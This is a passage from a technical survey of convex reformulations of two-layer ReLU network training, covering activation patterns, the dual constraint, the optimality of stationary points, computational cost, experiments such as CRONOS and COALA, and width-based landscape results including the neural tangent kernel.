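Wang and colleagues reach the equivalence without duality, by an argument that is easier to check. Take any network and sort its neurons by activation pattern and by the sign of the output weight. Within each group, add up the vectors |αⱼ|uⱼ, and use the sum as vᵢ or wᵢ. A sum of vectors from one cone stays in the cone, so the constraints hold. The outputs on the training examples do not change, because the ReLU is linear within the cone. The penalty cannot rise, since

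‖Σⱼ |αⱼ|uⱼ‖ ≤ Σⱼ |αⱼ|‖uⱼ‖ ≤ ½ Σⱼ (‖uⱼ‖² + αⱼ²).

The optimal value of the convex program is therefore no higher than the loss of any network. Mapping the program's solution back to weights gives a network with the same loss, so the convex program and the original training problem have the same optimal value.

Averaging two networks' weights blends unrelated neurons. The convex program avoids this by giving each pattern its own unknowns, so averaging two solutions blends only neurons that respond to the same examples, and the outputs on the training data are exactly the average of the two networks' outputs. But the program can have far more unknowns than the network has weights. A network with d inputs and m neurons has m(d + 1) weights, while the program has 2dP unknowns, where P is the number of patterns and can be enormous. Ergen and Pilanci describe this as a trade-off between non-convexity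 and high dimension. The program still improves on the best exact method they knew of before, which searched through the joint patterns of all m neurons and took time exponential in m. The convex program needs only the patterns that a single neuron can have.

The convex form removes several settings that an engineer would otherwise have to choose. A standard convex solver reaches the optimal value from any starting point, and the solution determines the number of neurons. Mishkin describes his doctoral project under Pilanci, *Convex Analysis of Non-Convex Neural Networks*, as offering "parameter-free global optimization". "Parameter-free" is fair for the learning rate and its schedule if the solver sets its own step sizes. An engineer still has to tune β, the strength of the weight decay, as in the news-sorting program of Bottou and colleagues.

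### Two small datasets

Ergen and Pilanci illustrate the program with three training examples, (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0). There are eight conceivable sequences of on and off, but only four can occur. The first two examples lie on the same line through the origin, on the same side of it, so any neuron without a bias switches them on or off together. For a neuron with input weights u = (g, h), the patterns are:

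| Pattern | (2, 2) | (3, 3) | (1, 0) | Condition on (g, h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | on | on | on | g + h ≥ 0 and g ≥ 0 |
| D₂ | on | on | off | g + h ≥ 0 and g ≤ 0 |
| D₃ | off | off | on | g + h ≤ 0 and g ≥ 0 |
| D₄ | off | off | off | g + h ≤ 0 and g ≤ 0 |

Neurons with pattern D₄ output zero on all three examples, so the program can leave them out. The predictions are

f₁ = (2, 2)·(v₁ − w₁ + v₂ − w₂),

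f₂ = (3, 3)·(v₁ − w₁ + v₂ − w₂),

f₃ = (1, 0)·(v₁ − w₁ + v₃ − w₃),

and the program is to minimise

½[(f₁ − y₁)² + (f₂ − y₂)² + (f₃ − y₃)²] + β(‖v₁‖ + ‖w₁‖ + ‖v₂‖ + ‖w₂‖ + ‖v₃‖ + ‖w₃‖),

where v₁ and w₁ satisfy the condition in the first row of the table, v₂ and w₂ the one in the second, and v₃ and w₃ the one in the third. There are twelve unknown numbers. The difference v₁ − w₁ is a linear model for all three examples, v₂ − w₂ is a correction that applies only to the first two, and v₃ − w₃ is a correction for the third. The penalty keeps only the pieces that reduce the error enough to pay for themselves.

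In general, n examples whose matrix X has rank r allow at most

2 Σ C(n − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to r − 1,

patterns, where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n − 1. For three examples in the plane the bound is six, and the aligned pair reduces it to four. Biases add patterns. Ergen and Pilanci note that a neuron with weights (1, 1) and bias −5 separates (3, 3) from (2, 2). A bias has the same effect as an extra input that always equals 1, which raises the rank here to three, and all eight sequences become possible.

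Wang and colleagues fully solve a second example, with training inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), answers 1, 0 and 0, and β = 0.1. The third input is the sum of the other two, so a neuron that is on for both of them must also be on for the third, and one that is off for both must also be off for the third. This leaves six of the eight on/off patterns. The optimal solution has a single non-zero vector, v = (0.86, −0.79), whose pattern is on, off, on. One neuron is therefore enough, with input weights of about (0.79, −0.73) and an output weight of about 1.08. The network predicts roughly 0.86, 0 and 0.07, and the loss including weight decay is about 0.129.

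We can use the dual constraint to confirm that no network of any width does better. The residual is about (0.141, 0, −0.068). The optimal neuron, scaled to length 1, has an alignment with the residual of exactly 0.1, which is the limit β. Among neurons that only the first example switches on, the best reaches 0.0999, and neurons with other patterns stay further below the limit. Adding a neuron would therefore never reduce the error by more than it increased the penalty.

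The same constraint bounds how far a network's loss is from optimal, and Pilanci and Ergen suggest this use for networks trained in the ordinary way. A network with all weights at zero has a loss of 0.5 on this dataset and a residual of (1, 0, 0). The neuron (1, 0) has an alignment of 1 with that residual, ten times the limit. Shrinking the residual to (0.1, 0, 0) satisfies every constraint and gives a dual value of 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.095. This shows, without solving the problem, that the optimal loss is between 0.095 and 0.5. On a large dataset, finding the neuron with the greatest alignment is the hard part.

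A network with more than one neuron has many optimal sets of weights here, but they are all versions of the same solution. Wang and colleagues proved that once a network has at least m* neurons, every optimal set of weights comes from a solution of the convex program by reordering and splitting neurons. Splitting replaces a neuron with several parallel copies, with both u and α multiplied by √γₖ in copy k, where the γₖ add up to 1. When Wang and colleagues ran gradient descent with five neurons on this dataset, both trials ended with five such copies of the one optimal neuron, up to numerical error.

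For some data, one pattern is enough. Ergen and Pilanci discuss examples that are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, which is possible only if there are at least as many inputs as examples. Any neuron u can then be replaced by the vector Xᵀ(Xu)₊, which gives the same outputs on the training data, is at most as long as u, and has no example on its negative side. The only pattern needed is therefore the one with every example on, and the program reduces to two vectors, v and w, with the constraints Xv ≥ 0 and Xw ≥ 0.

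### What a stationary point has solved

Gradient descent on the original problem can still stop at a point that is not optimal. Wang and colleagues use an example with one neuron, in which the input is 1, the answer is 1, and the loss is

(1 − α·max(0, u))² + ½(u² + α²).

The convex version minimises (1 − v + w)² + v + w over non-negative v and w. Its minimum is 0.75, at v = ½ and w = 0, which corresponds to u = α = 1/√2. If a run starts with a negative u and takes small steps, the neuron is off, so the error has no gradient, and weight decay shrinks both weights towards zero, where the loss is 1. If the "on" pattern is removed from the convex program, nothing is left that could fit the answer, and the optimum is also 1. The run therefore ends at the best solution available with the only pattern its neuron had.

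Wang and colleagues proved that every stationary point of the original loss corresponds to a global optimum of a restricted version of the convex program, which they call *subsampled*. The subsampled program includes only the activation patterns of the neurons at that stationary point. The loss there exceeds the true optimum by exactly the gap between the optimal values of the subsampled and full programs.

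The reason lies in the two derivatives that vanish for each neuron. With r again the residual, and no example exactly at a kink, they give

r·(Xuⱼ)₊ = βαⱼ and αⱼXᵀDⱼr = βuⱼ.

Taking the dot product of the second equation with uⱼ and substituting the first gives αⱼ² = ‖uⱼ‖², so each neuron's input and output weights have equal norm at a stationary point. For a nonzero neuron, the second equation then implies that XᵀDⱼr has length β. The dot product of DⱼXu with the residual r therefore has absolute value at most β for every unit vector u with the same pattern. This is the dual constraint of the full problem, but only for patterns that the network already has. These conditions are sufficient for a global optimum in a convex problem, so the stationary point is the best possible for those patterns. If it is not optimal for the full problem, some pattern that none of its neurons has must violate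 the constraint.

The loss has a kink, and therefore no gradient, where an example lies exactly on a neuron's boundary. To handle kinks, Wang and colleagues use Clarke's definition, by which a point is stationary if some weighted average of the gradients immediately around it is zero. They also use patterns with three values, for on, off and exactly on the boundary. Ergen and Pilanci later stated the theorem for ordinary on-off patterns. The two versions agree when no example is on a boundary, but the on-off version can fail at a kink. It fails, for instance, with the examples (1, 1) and (0, −1), both with answer 1, and one neuron with u = (0.949, 0) and α = 0.949, when β = 0.1. The second example lies exactly on the neuron's boundary. The loss falls whichever way the neuron's second weight moves, so the point is the top of a ridge, but it is still stationary in Clarke's sense. Both neighbouring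 on-off patterns allow a better solution, while the point is optimal under the three-valued pattern, which holds the second example on the boundary. This exception matters little for training, because even a tiny disturbance would push gradient descent off the ridge.

Based on these results, Pilanci and Ergen claim that backpropagation, by which they mean ordinary gradient training, is a heuristic for solving the convex program. Ergen and Pilanci compare it to an active-set method, a type of solver that works with a few variables at a time and swaps them as it goes. At any moment, a network with m neurons uses at most m of the program's P patterns. A pattern enters or leaves when a neuron's boundary moves across a training example. A proper active-set solver would look for a missing pattern that violates the constraint and add it, but gradient descent has no such step. Its patterns come from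 the random initialisation and from where the neurons happen to move.

Wider networks should get stuck less often because more neurons mean more patterns. In Pilanci and Ergen's experiment with five data points, runs with 8 neurons stalled above the convex optimum, and more of the runs reached it with 15 and with 50. Safran and Shamir's finding that bad minima disappeared with two extra neurons is consistent with this, although the theorem does not cover their loss, which had no weight decay.

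The theorem has limited use for predicting a run because it depends on the neurons' patterns at the end, which an engineer knows only once training has stopped. It does not predict how long the run will take or which patterns it will pass through. In practice, the theorem is useful for testing the finished network. Wang and colleagues turn it into a procedure that checks whether a given network is globally optimal, in time polynomial in the number of examples when the rank of the data is fixed.

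### Convex networks with infinitely many neurons

Researchers had found convex versions of network training well before 2020, but with infinitely many variables. In *Convex Neural Networks* (2006), Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues imagined a hidden layer containing every possible hidden neuron, which leaves only the output weights to learn. The network's output is linear in these weights, so training with a convex loss and an ℓ1 penalty is a convex problem. An ordinary network is a solution in which all but a few of the output weights are zero. The work was motivated by a conjecture, based on experience, that networks with many hidden neurons reach much the same error whatever their random initialisation. Bengio and colleagues neither proved nor refuted it, but they showed that for the hinge loss, which is common in classification, some optimal solution needs at most n + 1 hidden neurons.

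No computer can store infinitely many output weights, so Bengio and colleagues' algorithm adds one neuron at a time. At each step it computes how the loss would change with each prediction, finds the neuron whose outputs line up best with those derivatives, adds it, and readjusts all the output weights. It stops when the best match falls below the strength of the penalty, and they proved that the solution is then globally optimal. This stopping rule is essentially the dual constraint from Pilanci and Ergen's proof.

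The search is difficult because Bengio and colleagues worked mainly with threshold neurons, for which each search means finding the linear classifier with the smallest weighted number of errors, and this is NP-hard when the number of inputs can grow. For two inputs, they gave an exact method taking on the order of n³ operations. For more inputs, they suggested approximate classifiers, which lose the guarantee, and on a toy dataset one natural approximation did not come close to the exact answer. Results improved when they also adjusted the hidden neurons by gradient descent after each addition, so in practice the convex algorithm again relied on non-convex training.

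Francis Bach's *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (2017) treats infinitely wide ReLU networks in a similar way. The unknown is a measure μ that spreads positive and negative output weight over all vectors u of length at most 1. The network's output is the integral of (x·u)₊ with respect to μ, and the penalty is the total amount of weight. The problem is convex because the output is linear in μ. A finite network is a measure concentrated on a few points, and Pilanci and Ergen's proof uses this infinite version. But adding even one neuron meant finding the u that maximises r·(Xu)₊, and Pilanci and Ergen report that no efficient algorithm for this was known.

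Their activation patterns divide that search into P small convex problems, and the final program includes all the patterns at once, so it does not have to add neurons one by one. The two approaches scale similarly, though. Bengio and colleagues noted that an exact search for the best threshold neuron with d inputs is possible in time proportional to nᵈ log n. Both this time and the number of activation patterns are polynomial in n when d is fixed, and both grow exponentially with d. Pilanci and Ergen added a single finite program for the ReLU and weight decay that engineers use in practice.

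## How far convex reformulation reaches: cost, depth and results

To solve the convex program exactly, a computer has to list every activation pattern that a neuron can have on the training data. Ergen and Pilanci simplify the formula that counts them to

P ≤ 2r(e(n − 1)/r)ʳ,

where n is the number of examples, r is the rank of the data matrix and e ≈ 2.718. For data with d inputs, a standard solver then needs at most on the order of

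d³r³(n/r)³ʳ

operations. For a fixed r this is a polynomial in n, so they describe the method as a polynomial-time algorithm. It is practical when the rank is very low. A thousand examples with two inputs have at most 2,000 patterns, and the expression comes to about 10¹⁸, roughly a second's work for the fastest supercomputers.

Rank 9 is already out of reach. Ergen and Pilanci have this rank in mind for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, because a 3×3 filter covers only nine numbers at a time. A thousand examples of rank 9 can have about 5×10¹⁹ patterns, and they do if every set of nine examples is linearly independent. The factor (n/r)³ʳ is then about 10⁵⁵, and d³r³ raises the total to about 10⁶¹. The same supercomputer would need 10⁴³ seconds, while the universe is about 4×10¹⁷ seconds old. Doubling the number of examples multiplies the computation by 2²⁷,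 or 134 million. A real convolutional network needs even more computation, because every patch of every image counts as an example. For a thousand images with 900 patches each, (n/r)³ʳ is (900,000/9)²⁷ = 10¹³⁵.

### Working with fewer patterns

One remedy is to find the patterns of a simpler dataset. Ergen and Pilanci replace the data matrix with its best approximation of rank k, list the patterns of that matrix, and solve the program with those patterns and the original data. The cost falls to the order of d³k³(n/k)³ᵏ. They prove that the resulting loss is at most

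(1 + LRσ/β)²

times the optimum. Here σ is the largest singular value that the approximation discards, which measures how far the data extend in the directions left out. L and R bound the slopes of the loss and the activation, and β is the strength of the weight decay.

This guarantee is weak when β is small. In a synthetic test with σ = 1 and β = 0.1, it allows a loss 121 times the optimum if L and R are 1, although the measured losses were closer to the optimum. With β = 0.001, the value Ergen and Pilanci use for images, the same σ allows a loss about a million times the optimum. The rank k also has to be tiny. For a thousand examples with nine inputs, the computation takes about 10²⁰ operations at k = 2 and 10²⁷ at k = 3.

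Instead of listing patterns systematically, the computer can draw random weight vectors and record which examples each one switches on. In the small dataset from the previous section, (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0), the patterns D₂ and D₃ each turn up in one draw out of eight, and D₁ and D₄ each in three out of eight. Ergen and Pilanci's theorem implies that 48 draws find all four with a probability of at least 99 per cent. But finding every pattern takes at least as many draws as there are patterns, which is impractical when there are 5×10¹⁹. In practice, engineers sample a few thousand patterns and accept a solution that is optimal for those alone. Unlike in an ordinary network, no new patterns can appear during training.

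The loss in accuracy from sampling patterns has been bounded for one kind of data. Kim and Pilanci (2024), in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, assume that the entries of the data matrix are independent draws from a normal distribution and that the number of examples, n, grows in proportion to the number of inputs. They sample on the order of log n patterns, or m* if that is larger, where m* is the number of neurons in the exact solution. With high probability, the sampled program's optimum is at most C√(log 2n) times the true optimum, for some constant C. For 50,000 examples the square root is about 3.4. The theorem replaces an exponential number of patterns with a manageable one, but it still allows a loss several times too high, and real images are not made of independent random numbers. The approximation can be much better than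 the bound. In one of their experiments, with 300 examples and 10 inputs, about 30 neurons came close to the optimum, although the exact program has around 30¹⁰ unknowns.

### Experiments with two-layer networks

On small problems, the convex program reaches lower losses than SGD, but its advantage shrinks as the network gets wider. The five-point experiment in the previous section, with ten random starts at each width, is one example. Ergen and Pilanci found that the two methods' test performance on 90 small public datasets also grew closer as the width rose from 10 to 200. They also used a network with 50 neurons to predict each reading in heartbeat recordings from the previous three. SGD did not reach the convex optimum at any learning rate they tried, and its predictions were worse.

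Ergen and Pilanci ran their largest experiments on standard image collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, CIFAR-100 has the same number in a hundred classes, and Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 pictures of clothing in ten. The bound on the number of patterns for CIFAR-10 has about 5,000 digits, and they sampled 4,096 patterns. They also changed the penalty, because the exact convex counterpart of weight decay for a network with several outputs is a norm that is hard to handle in high dimensions. They penalised the square of the sum of each neuron's absolute output weights instead of the sum of their squares. This splits the program into a separate problem for each class. The table gives the highest test accuracy of each method.

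| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40.8% | 9.4% | 83.9% |
| Two layers, non-convex | 54.2% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Two layers, convex | 56.9% | 26.8% | 90.6% |
| K-means features, non-convex | 77.7% | 47.7% | 92.6% |
| K-means features, convex | 81.6% | 53.9% | 93.3% |

The convex models did better in every comparison, but convexity may not be the only reason. The convex program for CIFAR-10 has about 252 million unknowns, compared with 12.6 million weights in the ordinary network. Ergen and Pilanci also found that patterns taken from random convolutional filters worked substantially better than patterns from random weight vectors. Such filters build in the relationship between neighbouring pixels, which an ordinary fully connected network has to learn.

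Better inputs improved accuracy far more than convex training did. Extracting features from the images with k-means, a clustering method, added about 24 points on CIFAR-10 with either convex or non-convex training, while convex training added three or four. Deep convolutional networks, trained by non-convex methods, do better still. By 2016 the best of them exceeded 95 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 80 per cent on CIFAR-100.

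A lower training loss doesn't always mean better predictions. In *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) solved the convex program for shrunken images of handwritten digits with a high-precision solver and a medium-precision one. The medium-precision solution was more accurate on test images at every dataset size except the smallest, 100 examples.

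### Deeper networks and other architectures

*Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2021) extends the exact reformulation to networks with two successive ReLU layers. The architecture sums the outputs of several parallel three-layer sub-networks. The proof proceeds as for two layers, except that the dual has a constraint for every possible sub-network instead of every possible neuron. Once the patterns of both ReLU layers are fixed, a sub-network's output on the training data is linear in suitably rescaled weights. The convex program therefore multiplies the data by two pattern matrices, giving D₂D₁X instead of the two-layer program's DX.

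The number of combinations is much larger, because the second layer's pattern depends on all the first-layer neurons jointly. With m₁ neurons in the first layer of each sub-network, the cost is of the order of

d³m₁³n^(3(m₁+1)r).

For data of rank 9, the exponent of n is 27 for a two-layer network and 81 for a three-layer one with only two first-layer neurons.

The theorem also requires changes to the network and the penalty. Each sub-network has only one neuron in its second hidden layer, so Ergen and Pilanci consider the whole network closer in expressive power to a two-layer network than to an ordinary three-layer one. The first-layer weights have a fixed size limit instead of weight decay. Ergen and Pilanci conjecture that weight decay may be the wrong penalty for deep ReLU networks, and they leave convex programs for networks with more than three layers as an open problem.

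The three-layer program reached a lower training loss than SGD on all six public datasets tested, each with at most 120 examples, and a lower test error on five. On the sixth, a fertility dataset, its training loss was slightly lower, but its test error was 0.505 against 0.355 for SGD.

Transformers, the architecture of current language models, use attention layers to combine information from different parts of the input. In *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting*, Prakhya and Yurtsever (2026) credit Sahiner and colleagues with finite convex programs for self-attention and two alternatives to it in image transformers. These results concern individual modules, while a full transformer stacks many of them.

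Polynomial activations avoid patterns altogether. A neuron that squares its input contributes α(x·u)² = xᵀ(αuuᵀ)x to the output, so the whole network computes xᵀZx, where Z is the sum of the matrices αⱼuⱼuⱼᵀ. This is linear in Z, which has only d² entries however many examples there are. The penalty has to change, though. If every uⱼ has length 1 and the penalty is Σⱼ|αⱼ|, the smallest penalty for a given Z is the sum of the absolute values of its eigenvalues, which is a convex function. Ordinary weight decay on both layers would give each neuron a penalty proportional to |α|^(2/3), which is not convex. Prakhya and Yurtsever cite Bartan and Pilanci, who train polynomial networks through semidefinite programs, which are convex problems over matrices without negative eigenvalues.

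### Convex programs that remain intractable

Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever found an exact convex program for ReLU networks that needs no list of activation patterns (*Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, 2024). They write a neuron's inputs on the training data as Xu = z⁺ − z⁻, where neither vector has negative entries and z⁺·z⁻ = 0. Each example then has a positive entry in at most one of the two vectors, so z⁺ equals (Xu)₊, the neuron's output.

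For each neuron, the reformulation stacks z⁺, z⁻, the input weights and the output weights into one vector λ. The network's outputs, the weight decay and the condition z⁺·z⁻ = 0 all involve products of two entries of λ, and the matrix λλᵀ contains every such product. Adding these matrices over all neurons gives a single matrix Λ. The outputs are linear in Λ, so the loss is convex in Λ. The size of Λ depends on the number of examples, inputs and outputs but not on the width of the network.

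It is hard to ensure that Λ comes from a set of neurons. The part of Λ that belongs to z⁺ and z⁻ must be completely positive, which means it is a sum of matrices wwᵀ in which w has no negative entries. The sum of two completely positive matrices is also completely positive, so these matrices form a convex set. For a wide enough network, the program has the same optimal value as the original training problem. But minimising over this set is NP-hard. A solver must determine whether a matrix belongs to the set, and no fast test is known.

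Prakhya and colleagues therefore relax the condition and require only that the matrix has no negative entries and no negative eigenvalues. A computer can solve this version in polynomial time, but its optimum is only a lower bound on the loss, and the solution may not correspond to any network. To obtain weights, they use a heuristic to search for the nearest matrix that does, which is a non-convex problem. The resulting networks had test accuracy competitive with two methods based on infinitely wide networks.

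Even a search over discrete choices can have an exact convex form. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) treats networks whose weights take only a few values, encoded as zeros and ones. Its completely positive program minimises a linear function over all weighted averages of the matrices that valid choices produce. A linear function reaches its minimum over this set at one of the original matrices, so the program has the same optimal value as the discrete search. It is also just as hard to solve.

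Prakhya and Yurtsever's convex program for linear networks differs because the original problem is already easy. Without activations, the layers multiply into a single matrix whose rank is at most the width of the narrowest layer. The squared error is convex in that matrix, but the rank limit is not convex, since the average of two rank-1 matrices can have rank 2. Reduced-rank regression, a classical method, solves the problem anyway. The convex program handles any depth, but a network with 784 inputs and 10 outputs would need a matrix with nearly 1.9 million rows. Prakhya and Yurtsever call the program's value "primarily structural".

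### Training only the last layers convexly

The largest experiments apply the convex program to the end of a deep network and leave the rest to other methods. *CRONOS* (Feng, Frangella and Pilanci, 2024) presents a solver for the two-layer program with sampled patterns. The solver keeps separate copies of the unknowns for the squared error and for the penalty and constraints, updates them in turn, and gradually forces them to agree. The step that takes the most computation is solving a large system of linear equations, which the solver speeds up with a randomly constructed low-rank approximation. The paper proves that the solver approaches the optimum of the sampled program, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/K after K iterations.

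CRONOS-AM is a variant of CRONOS for deeper networks. If the earlier layers stay fixed, their outputs serve as the data for a two-layer network, so CRONOS can train the last two layers. CRONOS-AM alternates between this step and training the earlier layers with D-adapted Adam, a version of Adam that sets the learning rate automatically. There is no proof that the full procedure does better than ordinary training.

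Feng and colleagues compared it with six other optimisers on a four-layer network. Each task had two classes, so guessing gives 50 per cent, and the results are not comparable with the ten-class figures above. Each optimiser that needed a learning rate was run at five random rates between about 3×10⁻⁶ and 0.03. The table gives the best validation accuracy of each run, with a range where accuracy differed across the five rates.

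| Optimiser | CIFAR-10, two classes | ImageNet, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| CRONOS-AM | 90.5% | 88.47% |
| D-adapted Adam | 90.15% | 87.96% |
| Adam | 50.4–89.8% | 50.87–88.47% |
| AdamW | 50.04–90.25% | 50.87–87.46% |
| Yogi | 50.04–90.84% | 50.87–88.47% |
| Shampoo | 51.5–89.15% | 51.5–89.72% |
| SGD | 50.04–87.75% | 50.87–87.46% |

CRONOS-AM matched well-tuned optimisers without a search over learning rates, whereas a bad learning rate reduced the accuracy of those optimisers almost to chance. But D-adapted Adam also needs no search, and when used to train the whole network it came within about half a percentage point of CRONOS-AM's accuracy. CRONOS-AM uses D-adapted Adam for the earlier layers. The convex step therefore accounts for very little of the accuracy.

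The same paper uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With the pretrained model unchanged, a convex two-layer classifier on top scored 77.7 per cent, against 73.7 per cent for the best AdamW run. The AdamW baseline had only one linear layer on top, so the convex classifier's extra layer may explain part of the difference. After one round of ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-2 itself, the convex classifier scored 93.9 per cent and the AdamW baseline 93.7 per cent.

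*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) moves to models with up to 8 billion parameters. Preference learning uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, to steer a language model towards answers that people like. The paper's method, COALA, freezes the language model and feeds the numbers in its last layer (4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B) into a two-layer ReLU network. CRONOS trains this small network to tell good answers from bad ones. COALA then freezes the small network's first layer and adjusts the output weights with AdamW, which is a convex problem because only one layer changes.

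Feng and Pilanci use sampled patterns here too and describe the gap to the exact program as negligible, citing a theorem by Kim and Pilanci. The theorem is weaker than that claim, since it allows a factor that grows with the number of examples and assumes normally distributed data.

The main baseline was DPO, a common method that adjusts the language model to make the preferred answers more likely. The others were ORPO, a related method that needs no reference copy of the model, and plain supervised fine-tuning. To train Llama-3.1-8B on conversations between students and tutors, COALA used 17.6 per cent as much computation as DPO. A language model then compared each method's answers with GPT-4's. After a correction for length, COALA won 40.9 per cent of the time, DPO 40.7 per cent and ORPO 23.9 per cent. On film reviews, COALA won 27.6 per cent of the time and DPO 21.8 per cent. In a blind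 survey, 107 people chose COALA's answers as their favourites in 39.1 per cent of the tutoring comparisons and DPO's in 28.8 per cent.

As expected, COALA saves computation, because it trains a small network and leaves billions of weights unchanged. Feng and Pilanci test the convex step more fairly by comparing CRONOS with AdamW on the same frozen features. For Llama-3.1-8B, CRONOS picked the better answer 71.0 per cent of the time on the tutoring data, and AdamW 68.6 per cent. On UltraFeedback, a broader collection of preferences, CRONOS scored 57.7 per cent and AdamW 51.2 per cent, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

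The quality of the generated text is harder to attribute to convexity. Feng and Pilanci explain that the small network produces a score for comparing answers, separate from the frozen model's probabilities for whole responses. The win rates therefore also depend on how that score influences the text. Feng and Pilanci acknowledge that a global optimum for the small network can't make up for information missing from the frozen features, for example about highly nuanced styles of creative writing.

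## The view that width makes non-convexity harmless

Most engineers run gradient descent on the original loss instead of using a convex solver, and it usually reaches a low value anyway. One explanation is that the networks are wide. A few extra neurons removed the bad minima in Safran and Shamir's experiments, and theorists have proved stronger results for networks much wider than their task requires. Some of these results rule out bad valleys in the loss. Others show that gradient descent reaches zero loss and how fast it does so.

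### Losses without bad valleys

Networks without activation functions need no extra width to avoid poor local minima. In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi (2016) proved that the squared-error loss of these networks is non-convex but that every local minimum is global, at any depth and any widths. The smallest example is the loss ½(ab − 1)², where a and b are the network's two weights.

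Activations can reintroduce bad local minima, as the single ReLU did. Residual connections limit how bad these minima can be. *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?* proves that no local minimum of a nonlinear residual network has a higher loss than the best linear predictor.

Enough width rules out bad valleys, which are regions of weights that cannot be connected to the lowest loss without passing through higher loss. A sublevel set contains all weights with a loss of at most some value α. If every sublevel set is connected, there are no bad valleys. Nguyen (2019) proved in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* that there are no bad valleys if one hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, N, and the layers after it get steadily narrower. With 2N neurons in the first hidden layer, every sublevel set is connected.

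The theorem covers any convex penalty on the outputs, but the activation must increase everywhere. That excludes the ordinary ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, but allows the leaky ReLU, which multiplies them by a small positive number.

In a network with one hidden layer, the outputs of N neurons on N examples form a square matrix. If the matrix isn't invertible, the weights can move along a path of constant loss until it is. The output weights can then produce any predictions on those examples. Because the loss is convex in the output weights, a straight line leads from there down to the lowest value.

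*A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) later reduced 2N to N + 1 and proved that N neurons can be too few. Suppose a network with N hidden neurons and N outputs fits the data perfectly, and the answers form an invertible matrix. The matrix of hidden outputs must then be invertible too. Swapping two neurons gives another perfect fit but reverses the sign of that matrix's determinant. Any path between the two networks therefore passes through a point where the determinant is zero and the fit can't be perfect, so the two minima lie in separate valleys.

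One extra neuron removes the obstacle. With N + 1 neurons, the outputs of at least one are a linear combination of the others', so the others can take over its contribution while its output weight goes to zero. Its input weights can then change freely without affecting the loss, and it serves as the empty slot through which the other neurons can change places, like tiles in a sliding puzzle.

None of this determines how long training takes. Nguyen notes that connected sublevel sets do not ensure that gradient descent reaches a global minimum. The path down may include long flat stretches, where gradient descent does not move, and it may also lead off to infinity.

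In *Training (very) deep ResNets*, Peyré (2026) gives a simpler example than Furman and colleagues' of a loss with very flat saddles but no bad minima. He credits the analysis to Raphaël Barboni. Each of the network's L layers adds a correction, scaled by 1/L, to its input. In a simple linear case, a single complex number z describes the network. At depth 8, eight minima with zero loss surround a saddle at z = −8, where the loss is 1.

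The function |(1 + z/8)⁸ − 1|² has this shape. With u = 1 + z/8, it becomes |u⁸ − 1|², which has its saddle at u = 0 and one of its minima at u = 1. Halfway between them, at u = ½, the loss is (1 − 1/256)² ≈ 0.992. The curvature at the minimum is 128, so the learning rate for u can't exceed 2/128 = 1/64. At that rate, gradient descent needs about 667,000 steps to get from u = 0.1 to u = 0.5, and then about 45 more to reach 0.9.

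Added depth makes such saddles flatter. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) cites a proof that gradient descent can take time exponential in the depth, even for a linear network with one neuron per layer and a standard random initialization. Kawaguchi's theorem applies to that network, so every local minimum of its loss is global.

### The tangent kernel

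To prove anything about speed, theorists follow the network's predictions during training. Let u now be the vector of predictions on the n training examples, y the vector of answers, and ½‖u − y‖² the loss. With very small steps, the weights move along the negative gradient:

dw/dt = Σⱼ (yⱼ − uⱼ)∇f(xⱼ; w),

where f(xⱼ; w) is the prediction uⱼ. By the chain rule, prediction i changes at the rate ∇f(xᵢ; w)·dw/dt, and so

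du/dt = K(y − u), with Kᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ; w)·∇f(xⱼ; w).

The n × n matrix K is the *neural tangent kernel*. Each entry measures how much a step that corrects the prediction on one example changes the prediction on another. The equation is exact for any network, but K varies as the weights change during training.

If K stayed constant, the residual r = y − u would obey dr/dt = −Kr, and its component along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ would shrink in proportion to e^(−λt). K has no negative eigenvalues. If the smallest, λ_min, were positive, every component of the residual would shrink exponentially, and the loss would fall at least as fast as e^(−2λ_min t).

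K is exactly constant if we replace the network by its linear approximation at the starting weights w₀,

f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀).

This function can still be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in the weights, so its squared-error loss is convex. Training it is linear regression with the entries of ∇f(x; w₀) as the inputs. A very wide network stays close to this approximation throughout training, because many neurons contribute to the change in its output and the weights of each need to change only a little.

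Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, turned this into a proof for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. They fix the m output weights at random signs, scale the output by 1/√m, and train the input weights by gradient descent. Kᵢⱼ is then the dot product xᵢ·xⱼ times the share of neurons active on both examples. With many random neurons, that share is close to its average. They prove that λ₀, the smallest eigenvalue of the averaged matrix, is positive if no two inputs are parallel.

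Two examples of length 1 show how λ₀ depends on the data. If the angle between them is 60 degrees, a random neuron is on for both with probability 1/3, so the off-diagonal entry is cos 60° × 1/3 = 1/6. The diagonal entries are ½, and the eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3. At 10 degrees the eigenvalues are about 0.965 and 0.035. The smaller eigenvalue, λ₀, determines how fast the network learns to give the two inputs different answers, so learning to do this takes almost ten times as long at 10 degrees as at 60.

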